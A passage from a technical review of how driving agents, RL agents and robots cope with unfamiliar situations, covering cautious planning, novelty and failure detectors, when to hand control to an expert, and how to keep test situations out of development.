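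G is the destination, and the second term favours plans that end near it. Each plan's score is the lowest that any network gives it, and the formula selects the plan with the highest score.

Suppose three models score two plans at a roundabout, and both plans do equally well on the destination term. The numbers here are invented.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
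| Drive straight on | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Slow down and turn | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −6 |

A planner that had only model 1 would drive straight over the island. A planner that averaged the three models' scores would do the same, because driving straight on averages −4 and turning averages −5. The worst-case planner slows down and turns, because the lowest score for turning is −6, compared with −10 for driving straight on. The variance of the scores also helps detect out-of-distribution situations. It is 18 for driving straight on and about 0.7 for turning.

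The rule helps only if at least one model gives the bad plan a low score. It can also fail if one badly fitted model gives every sensible plan a low score, because that model would then determine the choice. The paper mentions softer rules for that case, such as using the lower part of the scores instead of only the lowest.

The planner builds each plan by adjusting it in small steps. Choosing from 64 ready-made plans typical of the autopilot's driving was 20 times faster and did no harm in familiar scenes. It performed noticeably worse in unfamiliar scenes, where a new road may need a path unlike any of the ready-made plans.

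### What the planners achieved

The table shows the percentage of successful runs. "Best case" uses the same kind of ensemble as "worst case" but relies on the most optimistic model.

| Agent | Input | Turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, worst case | Laser scans | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 |
| Ensemble, average | Laser scans | 84 | 98 | 38 | 65 |
| Ensemble, best case | Laser scans | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
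| Same kind of planner, one model | Laser scans | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| Direct imitation with commands such as "turn left" | Laser scans | 66 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Camera-based agent | Camera images | 0 | 50 | 8 | 20 |
| Teacher of the camera-based agent | Exact simulator data | 3 | 5 | 0 | 65 |

The gap between success rates of 42% and 6% on roundabouts is the best evidence for caution. Both planners had several models, so the difference comes from how they combined the scores. The case for the worst-case rule in particular is weaker, because averaging did better on hills and about as well elsewhere. The standard errors are also large (about 6 percentage points for both planners on roundabouts, and 14 on turns), and the lead over a single model on turns, 87% against 74%, is within the error range. The best planner still failed on most roundabouts.

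The camera-based agent learned from a teacher that received exact data from the simulator instead of images. The teacher did no better on turns or roundabouts, so the camera probably doesn't explain the 0% and 8%. Both agents had apparently learned something about driving in one town that didn't apply elsewhere.

CARNOVEL also reports infractions per kilometre, which can be misleading here. On roundabouts, the camera-based agent had a slightly lower rate than the worst-case planner but succeeded about a fifth as often. An agent can lower its rate by driving a long way between infractions, even if it never reaches its destination.

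To test detection, the experimenters collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at its uncertainty four seconds before each one. The ensemble's variance gave useful warning, but the single-model planner's likelihood score did not. However, *Mimir* (2025) argues that training several models makes such a system much more expensive to deploy.

A later camera-based agent did far better on the same tasks without worst-case planning. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that it succeeded on 83% of turns, 100% of hills, 80% of roundabouts and 76% of busy-town runs. The agent receives a camera image, its speed and points along the route. It fits a smooth curve through the points and chooses its next goal as a distance along the curve and an offset to one side. A goal such as "twenty metres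 ahead, in the centre" therefore means much the same on a roundabout as on a straight road. The agent then uses a model of how a car moves to turn the goal into steering and braking.

This suggests that much of the difficulty in CARNOVEL came from the shape of the road, which an agent can get from its route. Using the route is a good engineering solution, but it wouldn't help an agent avoid a vending machine, because route points don't show obstacles.

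### Tests that agents have already practised

The CARNOVEL paper criticizes the CARLA Challenge for letting entrants train on the test scenarios, with only the weather, starting positions and traffic density varied. The paper points out that two of its baselines, the camera-based agent and the single-model planner, had success rates near 100% on the Challenge after training in one town and driving in another. On CARNOVEL's roundabouts their success rates were 8% and 20% respectively, so driving in a second town was evidently not much of a test of novelty.

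Gerstenecker and colleagues made the same complaint about newer CARLA benchmarks in 2026, and the rules of their own benchmark, Fail2Drive, forbid training on its scenarios. Seven learned agents succeeded 22.8% less often on average on the changed routes than on the matching ordinary ones. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's data completed 95% of the changed routes, so nearly all were passable.

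The four strongest learned agents coped best with changes they only had to ignore, such as roadworks in the next lane. Their combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) fell by 7.2% when they had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar ahead, such as an animal. It fell by 33.6% when they had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle or layout, and by 53.6% when they needed behaviour that was rare in training, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. In one scenario of this last type, pedestrians walk along the car's lane, and the car should follow slowly or overtake safely. SimLingo, a vision-language driving model with one front camera, hit them in 87% of cases.

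To steer round an obstacle, agents often relied on a cue that happened to accompany it in training. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions, had a perfect score at a construction site with traffic cones. But it had learned to avoid the cones, so when the experimenters removed them and left the large warning sign, it scored zero even though the obstruction was still there.

Newer systems have narrowed the gap. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) further trained a driving model on situations from its own drives, including the moments before an expert had to take over. The model beat SimLingo by about eight percentage points on the changed routes, and it slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads. *AutoAgent0* (2026) added a supervising layer to existing drivers and raised the success rate of one of them, BridgeDrive, from 75.0% to 85.3%. The largest gains came on routes that called for unusual behaviour,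 and steering round unfamiliar obstacles remained the weakest category. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports 94% for BridgeDrive with a system that improves in stages. This result is weaker evidence that the system can handle novelty if any of the changed routes contributed to those improvements.

### Caution in reinforcement learning

An RL agent can be cautious in a similar way, by predicting the results of its actions and avoiding those that might end badly. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, call their version CARL. The agent first practises in varied simulated settings where accidents do no harm, and trains an ensemble to predict what each action will lead to. In an unfamiliar setting, it scores a sequence of actions A by

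R_λ(A) = R(A) − λ · g(A)

R(A) is the predicted reward, g(A) is the share of models that predict a catastrophe at each step, summed over all steps, and λ sets how much g(A) counts against the reward. Say a tight turn has a predicted reward of 90, but two of five models predict that the car will touch the road edge at one step, so g is 0.4. A wide turn has a predicted reward of 70 and no predicted contact. With λ at 100, the tight turn scores 90 − 100 × 0.4 = 50 and the wide turn scores 70, so the agent takes the wide turn. With λ at 20, the tight turn scores 82, so the agent takes that one instead.

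In the driving test, a simulated car had to turn right round a corner without touching the edges of the road. The agent received the car's position, speed and steering angle, but no images. It trained with cars 0.05 to 0.1 units wide, and Zhang and colleagues tested it with cars up to 0.2 units wide. The agent wasn't given the width, so it could discover the change only from what happened as it drove.

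With cars of familiar width, caution slightly reduced reward. With wider cars, the cautious agent generally had fewer collisions than the alternatives, and at the greatest width it was the only one that completed the turn. It drove more slowly and swung wider, and in some runs it overshot, reversed and finished the turn. The agent was therefore able to carry on with a car twice as wide as any it had practised with. It also kept learning during the ten test episodes, so caution doesn't explain all of the result, but it was already ahead at the start, when it had little new experience to learn from.

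A second kind of caution worked less well. The agent judged each sequence by the worse half of its predicted rewards, without predicting catastrophes separately. On a running robot with a disabled foot, its reward was about 750, compared with nearly 1,200 for an agent with no added caution and about 1,400 for the one that avoided predicted catastrophes. When rolling two balls in a robotic hand, it dropped them more often than the agent with no added caution. Avoiding low rewards may have worked poorly because a low reward can mean slow progress as well as danger. However, the agent that avoided predicted catastrophes needed someone to label the catastrophic states during training.

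Caution can also reduce one danger while increasing another. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent a longer pole to balance on a cart, it kept the pole more upright by using more of the rail, which brought the cart closer to falling off the end.

*SAFER* (2026) uses much the same formula for driving in CARLA, subtracting a collision penalty from each manoeuvre's predicted return. It acknowledges that a world model is reliable only in situations its training data covers, and deliberately includes failed driving in that data. But in a truly new situation, the agent still relies on a collision predictor that may be wrong.

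### Caution at a busy junction

*UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) tested caution in offline RL, where an agent learns from recordings without trial and error. The agent had to turn left across a CARLA junction with six other vehicles. It received overhead images of the road and traffic, and its own position and velocity. Two sets of networks predicted how the traffic would respond to each possible plan. The ordinary version used both sets of predictions, while the pessimistic version used only the set that forecast the lower total reward.

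From familiar starting positions, the ordinary version succeeded in 63% of scenarios and the pessimistic one in 50%. From new starting positions, the ordinary version succeeded in 43% and the pessimistic one in 53%. Like CARL, the pessimistic version did worse in familiar settings and better in new ones. But there were only 30 scenarios of each type, so the gain amounts to three more successes, and moving the vehicles' starting positions is a mild change. The pessimistic version's successful turns from new positions were also slightly slower, averaging 13.6 seconds compared with 13.1 for the ordinary version.

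Diehl and colleagues ran a second test with recorded motorway traffic, where the pessimistic version succeeded in 53% of episodes and the ordinary one in 60%. The pessimistic version changed lanes less often, so other vehicles trapped it more often, and some hit it from behind. Part of the gap comes from the test, because the recorded vehicles followed their original paths and couldn't brake for a car that wasn't in the recording.

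An agent that only imitated the recorded driving failed every time at the junction. Once it had stopped, it didn't set off again. UMBRELLA used the same imitation policy to suggest actions, but it also predicted their results, which allowed it to get moving. In this case, planning ahead contributed more than pessimism to the agent's ability to carry on.

Recent tests of RL agents in unfamiliar CARLA towns have produced very different results. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) concluded that manoeuvres learned for a particular junction or speed don't carry over to unseen traffic or road shapes. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three agents trained in one town had mean success rates between 5.8% and 14.3% in four others. In *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026), an agent that trains on a world model's predictions reached 36.6% in one unseen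 town and 85.6% in another. *CORAL* (2026), whose agent receives laser scans, reports between 68% and 99% across eight towns, including the training town.

The routes and traffic differed, so these figures can't rank the methods, but they show that "success in an unseen town" means little by itself. The agent that reached the fewest destinations in *DriveVLM-RL* had also learned to assess risk. Its caution made its collisions in the unseen towns milder, at an average of 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two agents.

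### Passing when there is room and stopping when there isn't

A success rate based on reaching the destination can't reward an agent for stopping where the road is closed. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, built scenes that reward stopping. In one, two parked cars leave a gap that shrinks from one version of the scene to the next, going from 3.64 metres to nothing in 12 steps. The researchers labelled the four narrowest versions as blocked and measured how often each driving agent tried to pass and how often it got through without contact.

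CARLA's usual driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. On the blocked versions, SimLingo drove on into the parked cars every time and averaged 52.2 points, while the three agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A developer who chose agents by this score would pick SimLingo over the agents that stopped.

Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy:

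decision accuracy = ½ [P(clean pass | passable) + P(stop | blocked)]

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always drives on scores at most 0.5. The measure also covers left turns across oncoming traffic, where the agent should wait if the gaps are too short. The rule-based expert scored 0.74 and the best learned agent, TFv6, scored 0.60. BridgeDrive, which succeeded on 75% of Fail2Drive's changed routes, scored 0.26. It didn't stop at any blocked gap and often hit something where there was room to pass.

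An agent that stopped for a closed road didn't always wait for traffic. TFv6 stopped in all 12 of its runs at the blocked gap, but waited in only 6 of the 29 cases where oncoming traffic left too little time to cross. Most of the other learned agents never waited, and the expert waited in 13 cases.

Some agents also stopped when they could have gone on. When Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine and two bins by an open road, TFv6 stopped without passing in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing stuck out into its lane. In another scene, a vending machine reached about half a metre into the lane but left at least 2.32 metres free. TFv6, BridgeDrive, SimLingo and the expert all hit it in every run. TF++, which uses a camera and laser scans, passed it cleanly in 8 runs, stopped without passing in 25 and hit it in 3. Among TFv6, TF++, BridgeDrive and the expert, the expert had the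 highest driving score and TF++ the lowest.

Training an agent to pass through gaps more often can remove its ability to stop at blocked ones. Bulat and colleagues also tested a navigation policy for a simulated warehouse robot. It passed cleanly in 40 of 115 runs where the gap was wide enough, and it stopped at blocked gaps in one of three settings. Two versions with additional training passed more gaps cleanly, but neither stopped at blocked gaps any more.

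## Does an agent know when to hand over control?

An agent that cannot get past or around an obstacle may still be able to ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether an RL agent would ask at the right moment in CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent sees the screen as an image, and earns 10 points if it reaches a coin and nothing otherwise. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and run on to the wall. The agent had learned to go right, which reached the coin in training but not always in the test levels. This failure is called goal misgeneralization.

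The expert was a second RL agent, trained on the test levels. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose that agent's next action. In one version, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Four other versions used similar measures of confidence, such as how evenly the agent spread its probability over the possible actions. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the agent's confidence on the training levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, covered the least confident fifth of training steps. They ran every version on 1,000 levels.

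All five versions did better than the agent alone, even when requests were rare, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent seldom asked for help when it reached the misplaced coin. It asked mainly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended. Late help is still somewhat useful in CoinRun, presumably because the expert can walk the agent back, but it would be much less useful to a car that had already hit a vending machine.

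The request rates also suggest that the change to new levels hardly affected the agent's confidence. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of training confidence, the agent made requests on close to 20% of steps in the test levels, and the rates at other percentiles matched similarly. If the new levels had lowered its confidence overall, it would have made requests more often.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map normal observations close to a single point and scores new ones by their distance from it. The version that received the screen image, in which the coin takes up very few pixels, barely beat the confidence scores. The version that received the agent's internal features, the numbers its network computes just before it chooses an action, did better. But an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did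 about as well as the detectors and clearly better than the confidence scores. Random requests fall throughout the level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin.

To measure how much improvement was still possible, the experimenters trained two more programs on the test levels, with the expert available, to choose which agent should act at each step. Both far outperformed every other method, and even the expert working alone. The program that received the image gave the expert control on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The program that received the first agent's internal features gave the expert control more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps) than when it was present (6.1%), mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

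Trinh and colleagues infer that the features don't represent the coin at all, since an agent rewarded for running right doesn't need to detect it. Their evidence is indirect, and a more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to find the coin from the features, as Cercola and colleagues did for obstacles in a driving model. If the inference is right, no threshold on the agent's confidence could have made it ask for help at the coin.

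### What help costs

Trinh and colleagues compared methods at equal request rates and put no price on a request. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, added one in a benchmark called YRC-Bench, after "yield and request control". A novice agent has mastered its training tasks and then faces different ones, with an expert at hand that can do them well. At each step a program called the coordinator decides which of the two acts, so it can take control back from the expert as well as hand it over. The coordinator has access to the observation and the novice's internal features, but not to anything inside the expert. During its training it never meets the expert or the test tasks, so the experimenters chose its settings with a simulated stand-in for the test. (The expert in CARNOVEL only supplies demonstrations and doesn't take the controls.)

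The benchmark has 19 environments from three existing collections:

| Collection | Environments | What the novice receives | How the novice learned | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 3 | Symbols for nearby cells, no images | RL | Larger grids, such as 8 by 8 cells after training on 5 by 5 |
| Procgen (video games, including CoinRun) | 11 | Images of the screen | RL | Harder versions of the same games |
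| CLIPort (a robot arm that follows written instructions) | 5 | Colour and depth images | Imitation of 100 demonstrations | New object shapes and colours |

Sixteen of the 19 therefore use images, and 11 of those have a novice trained by RL. In MiniGrid and Procgen the expert is an RL agent trained on the test tasks, and in CLIPort it is a hand-written program.

On a step where the expert acts, the reward is

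r_t = R(s_t, a_t) − α · R̄

R(s_t, a_t) is the task's own reward, and R̄ is the expert's average reward per step when it does the whole task. The user sets α between 0 and 1 according to how expensive the expert's time is. The novice's steps have no deduction.

Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1. With α at 0.4, each expert step subtracts 0.04 points. An agent that earns 9 points with 50 expert steps loses 2 and scores 7, while the expert alone loses 4 and scores 6. If α is below 0.2, the expert alone scores higher than this agent. At α = 1, the expert alone scores 0, however well it does the task.

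Users will disagree about α, so Danesh and colleagues test each method at six values from 1/6 to 1, plot net reward against α, and score the method by the area under the curve. If behaviour stays the same at every α, the agent in the example scores about 5.1 and the expert alone about 3.5. A novice that earned only 5 points and never asked for help would score about 4.2, more than the expert.

That ranking makes sense if all six penalties for expert steps are equally likely. It makes less sense for a safety engineer, who may accept many expert steps to avoid one accident. The score also doesn't measure harm separately, as HASARD does. In CoinRun, for example, running into a monster and running out of time both earn zero.

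The formula omits a penalty for switching control between the agent and the expert. *Problem setting*, a documentation page for duo-ai, a software package for the same problem, includes one. If each switch also carried a penalty of 0.04, the agent that nets 7 would still net 6.96 if it handed over once, halfway through. If it alternated with the expert at every step, it would switch 99 times and net 3.04. The penalty would probably need to be higher for a human expert who had to take control for a twentieth of a second at a time.

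### No method wins often

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and trained more than 2,600 coordinators. No method had the best score in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in advance, was again competitive and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. It might do worse if switches were penalized, since random requests keep passing control back and forth.

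The count of wins somewhat exaggerates how inconsistent the results are. Several of the 23 methods are very similar, such as five confidence scores calculated from the same network outputs, so they split the wins between them. The count also includes only first places, so a method that came second everywhere would have no wins.

Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, mostly in Procgen and CLIPort. Deep SVDD ran with the default settings of a standard software library, so tuning might have improved its results. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple scores are often enough when a change affects how well the agent behaves more than how the scene looks. That is plausible for Procgen, where the test levels are harder versions of familiar games.

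They also trained coordinators with access to the test tasks and the expert, to estimate what was achievable. The ordinary methods came close to this level in three environments (a MiniGrid room with a locked door, a MiniGrid room with a gap in a wall of lava, and a Procgen climbing game), but in none of the CLIPort tasks. On one packing task, the best ordinary method scored 0.73, while the weakest coordinator with test access scored 0.83. In 15 of the 19 environments, the coordinators with test access did better with the raw observation than with only the novice's internal information. This fits the CoinRun result, and suggests that training an agent to do a task alone teaches it little about when to ask for help.

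The privileged coordinators serve as the standard for comparison because human judgment would be a poor one. According to duo-ai's *Skyline* page, a situation that is hard for an AI agent may look easy to a person, and vice versa, so a human supervisor can't easily tell when the agent needs help.

### New situations and situations that need help

*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the benchmark, describes its aim as recognising when an agent is likely to fail in a novel situation. This is different from recognising novelty. A robot may cross a repainted corridor without trouble even though it looks unfamiliar, while Hoel and colleagues' agent crashed at an ordinary junction in traffic similar to what it was trained on.

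Even a likely failure is not quite the same as a need for help, because the expert may fail too. What matters is how much better the expert would do:

expected result with the expert − expected result without > cost of asking

In the first of three invented cases, the agent gets past an unfamiliar mailbox safely 98% of the time and the expert 99%. In the second, the agent handles a familiar but difficult turn safely 80% of the time and the expert 99%. In the third, a fallen tree blocks the road and neither can get past. A novelty detector would ask for help at the mailbox and the tree, but the expert makes much difference only at the turn.

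A simulator can measure this difference directly by running the same moment twice. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied an exploring robot that a human supervisor can redirect. They replayed 40 simulated moments with and without an intervention from a model of a human operator. The robot covered an average of 7.7 square metres more with the intervention. A benchmark could label every moment this way and score the agent's requests for help against the labels, though it would need to repeat each run many times wherever outcomes depend on chance.

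Several detectors for robot arms and other machines now try to predict failure instead of novelty. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested one such detector on imitation learners that received camera images, using three simulated tasks and two on real robots. A detector that looked only for unusual observations raised an alarm in about three quarters of successful runs.

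FIPER raises an alarm only when it detects two signals at once. The first is novelty. FIPER trains one network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on familiar observations, and the copy is poor on unfamiliar ones. The second is uncertainty about what to do. FIPER samples many action sequences from the policy and checks whether they fall into a few clear groups or scatter. Clear groups don't count as uncertainty, because a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but scatter suggests that the policy has no definite plan.

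FIPER caught 91% of failures when it required both signals, but it also raised a false alarm in 35% of successful runs. When either signal was enough, it caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. Requiring both signals with a stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 16% and caught 72% of failures.

The combined rule would probably have missed the CoinRun agent's failure, because the rule requires uncertainty and the agent ran past the misplaced coin with little uncertainty about its next action. FIPER works if policies become uncertain when they are about to fail, which seems to be true for many robot tasks but not for an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

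Other detectors use a different part of the policy's computation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, built a policy that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions. Their detector measures whether this refinement follows the course the policy learned from expert demonstrations. On simulated robot-arm tasks, with and without changes such as a different camera angle or lighting, it distinguished failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.843 for an earlier detector. At its working threshold, it caught 77.9% of failures and wrongly flagged 8.5% of successes.

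The right moment to hand over may also come after the novelty appears. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, point out that an unfamiliar object can be in view long before the robot needs help with it, while the robot may start to act erratically only after it has made a mistake. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to open a drawer and then grasp an object that lay in an unfamiliar pose. A simulated expert took over at one of six fixed times, and the robot then trained on what the expert did. With the same number of expert actions, the robot later succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over at once and 78% if it had taken over at step 80. When the expert took over early, many of its actions went into opening the drawer, which the robot could already do.

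This experiment measures how much the robot learns from help, and it doesn't penalize a late takeover if the expert can still finish the task. Zhao and colleagues' method does adjust its timing, though. It lowers the threshold when the expert has to begin by undoing the robot's last movement, so that the next request comes sooner, and raises it when the expert does just what the robot would have done.

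### Experts who are slow, busy or unhelpful

The expert in YRC-Bench is a program that answers within the same step, and every request for help carries the same penalty. Danesh and colleagues list the use of a program and the fixed penalty as limitations, since people vary in skill and judgement, and how much an interruption disrupts them depends on what else they are doing. Newer work has relaxed each of the three assumptions, though not all of them together.

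Zhang and colleagues also used an AI agent based on GPT-6 Astra as the expert, letting it take over a real robot that was folding clothes. After the robot trained on six of the AI agent's recoveries, its success rate without help rose from 30% to 100% over 20 trials. But the AI agent had first practised the task on that robot, including takeovers from half-folded clothes, so the situation was hardly new to it. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) uses no outside expert. It adds a learned correction to the agent's normal action, but only for known kinds of change.

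Jiang and colleagues used offline RL on data from 134 simulated missions to train a robot to decide when to ask a human supervisor for help. The robot received its own recent movements, its progress and a map of nearby obstacles, but no camera images. It was also trained to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much it would make after a human intervened. After training, it asked mostly when it predicted little progress alone, and more often when it predicted that the human would be useful.

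Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors while they checked photographs of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute missions: one in which the robot never asked for help, one in which it asked whenever it had stood still or found nothing new for several seconds, and one in which it followed the learned rule.

| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
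| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per mission | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of requests that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot achieved more with fewer interruptions when it used the learned rule. However, people didn't trust it more or rate its requests as more useful. Most of them were new to supervising robots.

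The study also shows how long a real handover takes. After a request, the robot took an average of 11 seconds to get going again under the learned rule and 14 seconds under the fixed one, but the difference was not statistically significant. These times include the time for the person to react and for the intervention to take effect. A car at 30 km/h covers about 92 metres in 11 seconds. The study's simulations left out this delay because the simulated operator responded immediately.

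*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes this delay in a mathematical model. Several AI agents do office tasks for one person, who is available in any period with probability *a* and can answer one question at a time. If *a* is 0.2, a question waits five periods on average for an answer, even when it is the only one. The model has separate penalties for delay, interrupting the person, the time the answer takes, and each attempt by an agent to find the information itself.

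Wang and colleagues prove that the best moment to ask depends on more than an agent's own uncertainty. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because it can do that work while it waits. No method that scores each agent's question separately can always find the best order, because answering one question delays all the others. Their rule instead estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 artificial cases, it came within 0.07% of the optimum on average, and its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask.

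The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the agents know the relevant probabilities, which would be hard to estimate for a situation nobody has foreseen. It also assumes that waiting does no harm beyond the lost time. A car approaching a vending machine has no other task to do while it waits, and it needs a safe way to slow down or stop before anyone can answer.

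## How are methods chosen and results checked without seeing the test situations?

Developers must choose the settings for every detector, emergency response and rule for requesting help before the agent encounters anything new. If they choose an alarm threshold by trying several on unfamiliar situations and keeping the best, those situations become part of the development data. For example, if a developer picks the threshold that stops the car in front of a vending machine, the car's success there is weak evidence that it would stop for a fallen tree.

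Scores from development conditions can greatly overstate how well a controller handles new situations. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a controller for the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. Language-model agents had tuned the controller in CARLA, always on dry asphalt and from one starting state, and it succeeded in 90.11% of trials under those conditions. The researchers then ran it in 1,152 combinations of weather, waiting time and other settings. The car turned to within 10 degrees of the target in only 18.7% of these trials, and in 16.9% it was also settled enough to drive on. Part of the drop probably comes from the test design, which also changed the speed and angle at which the controller switches between phases of the turn. Many trials therefore combined a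 new situation with a worse-tuned controller.

The choice of score mattered too. When Chandra Shekar and colleagues used a looser score based on the car's final heading, the setting that had ranked worst came out best. Developers therefore have to choose a method without using the test situations and check that the score measures what it appears to measure. They can do both in the simulator, but neither shows that the simulator resembles a real road.

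### Keeping the test situations out of development

A sound protocol needs four separate sets of situations. For a car that should cope with unexpected obstacles, they might look like this:

| Set | Example | What developers may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training situations | Drives on empty roads | Train the policy and fit the detector |
| Normal episodes | More drives on empty roads, kept out of training | Set the alarm threshold and count false alarms |
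| Development novelties | Rubbish containers, parked motorcycles | Compare methods and adjust their settings |
| Sealed novelties | Fallen trees, loose animals | Run one final test |

Information can leak from one set to another at every step. During training, it can leak in through components that the developers did not build. For example, if a driving model uses a vision network that someone else trained on photographs from the web, those photographs probably included many fallen trees. A fallen tree in the road is then new to the driving policy but not to the vision network, which may make a detector built on that network perform better or worse.

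The usual mistake with normal episodes is to shuffle the images before splitting them into training and held-out sets. Maguire and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 72,000 images from one hour of driving. If a developer held out a random tenth of these images to choose the threshold, about 99% of them would have a neighbour in the training data recorded a twentieth of a second earlier or later. The autoencoder would reconstruct the held-out images almost as well as its training images, so the threshold would be too low and the car would raise more false alarms on its next drive. Splitting the data by whole drives avoids this. Mittag and colleagues similarly use different random seeds in their lunar lander benchmark for the flights that fit the detectors and the flights that test them.

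Development novelties cause trouble when they resemble the sealed ones too closely. A vending machine and a cash machine are both upright boxes by the road, so tuning a method on one and testing it on the other barely tests it on anything new. It is safer to hold out whole families of novelty, so that a method developed on stationary objects is tested on, say, animals or weak brakes. Some evaluations have no separate development set. Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned their emergency brake on the same 150 scenes on which they reported results, and the CARLA Challenge let entrants train on its test scenarios. Maguire and colleagues describe no separate obstacles for choosing the settings of their search, such as how quickly it stops experimenting.

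Each use of the sealed set reveals a little about it. If a team watches its car hit a fallen tree, changes the steering rule and runs the test again, the tree is now part of the development set. Comparing final scores also uses up the test, because the best score is partly luck. If 20 methods would each succeed 70% of the time in the long run, and each is tested on its own 100 sealed episodes, the best score will be between 78% and 79% on average. A team that picks the top-scoring method needs fresh episodes to find out that it is no better than the rest. One safeguard is to have someone outside the team hold the sealed situations, run the test and publish how often each team has taken it.

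*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (2026) separates these uses for a robot that improves through practice. The experimenters use one set of starting arrangements to decide whether a new policy should replace the old one. They also run a 200-episode audit on other arrangements, but its result doesn't affect that decision. They never use results from the two final test sets to select policies or change the training. One of those sets contains 1,000 newly sampled arrangements of the same tasks, so it resembles held-out game levels more than out-of-distribution situations.

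### A rehearsal with a weaker agent

A team may have no suitable novelties for development. Danesh and colleagues faced this problem in YRC-Bench, because the coordinator, which chooses between novice and expert, could not meet the expert or the test tasks during development. Their answer was a simulated validator, which rehearses the test using only training material:

| Role | In the real test | In the rehearsal |
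|---|---|---|
| Agent that may need help | The novice | A deliberately weakened novice |
| Agent that gives help | An expert at the test tasks | The real novice |
| Tasks | Test tasks | Training tasks |

The real novice has mastered the training tasks, so it can serve as the expert for a weakened novice on those tasks. A coordinator that can detect when the weakened novice should hand control to the real one may also be able to detect when the real novice should hand control to the expert.

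To choose a confidence threshold, Danesh and colleagues ran the weakened novice on training tasks 64 times and recorded its confidence at each step. They used every tenth percentile of these values from 0 to 100 as a candidate threshold. They tried each candidate in the rehearsal, and for the real test they kept the one that had earned the highest average reward.

The rehearsal is realistic only if the weakened novice does about as badly on the training tasks as the real novice does on the test tasks. Training enough weakened agents to match the two exactly would have taken too much computation, so Danesh and colleagues accepted any weakened novice that met two looser conditions. If G is an agent's average total reward per episode, the conditions are

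G(weakened novice, training tasks) ≤ 5 × G(novice, test tasks)

G(weakened novice, training tasks) ≤ ½ × G(novice, training tasks)

Suppose the novice averages 8 points on the training tasks and 3 on the test tasks. A weakened novice that matched this test performance exactly would average 3 on the training tasks. The conditions allow any average up to 4, because half the training score (4) is a stricter limit than five times the test score (15). The fivefold limit matters only when the novice's test score is less than a tenth of its training score. Neither condition sets a minimum, so a weakened novice that scored almost nothing would also qualify.

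Checking the first condition requires the novice's average score on the test tasks, which reveals a little information about the test. Danesh and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict test performance without knowing something about how the test differs from training. That is reasonable for a video game, but for a car, someone would have to let it drive unaided into the dangerous situations and count the crashes. If nobody has foreseen a situation, the score can't be measured in advance. A developer could instead guess a range of scores, build a weakened novice for each, and check whether the same method performs best every time.

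How the novice is weakened also matters, and the paper describes this inconsistently. According to the main text, the weakened novice trained on fewer tasks, but according to the appendix, it had half the usual amount of training in MiniGrid and Procgen, and 10 demonstrations instead of 100 in CLIPort. An agent trained on fewer tasks fails on the others, which imitates novelty fairly well. A half-trained agent may perform poorly on every task. Its low confidence would then reflect a lack of training, and a threshold that suits it might not suit a skilled agent in an unfamiliar situation.

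### How well the rehearsal worked

To measure how much the rehearsal worsened their results, Danesh and colleagues replaced it with a perfect validator, which tested the candidates with the real novice, the real expert and tasks of the same kind as the test tasks. This barely improved the results in most of the 19 environments. The exceptions were CoinRun and Bossfight, a combat game.

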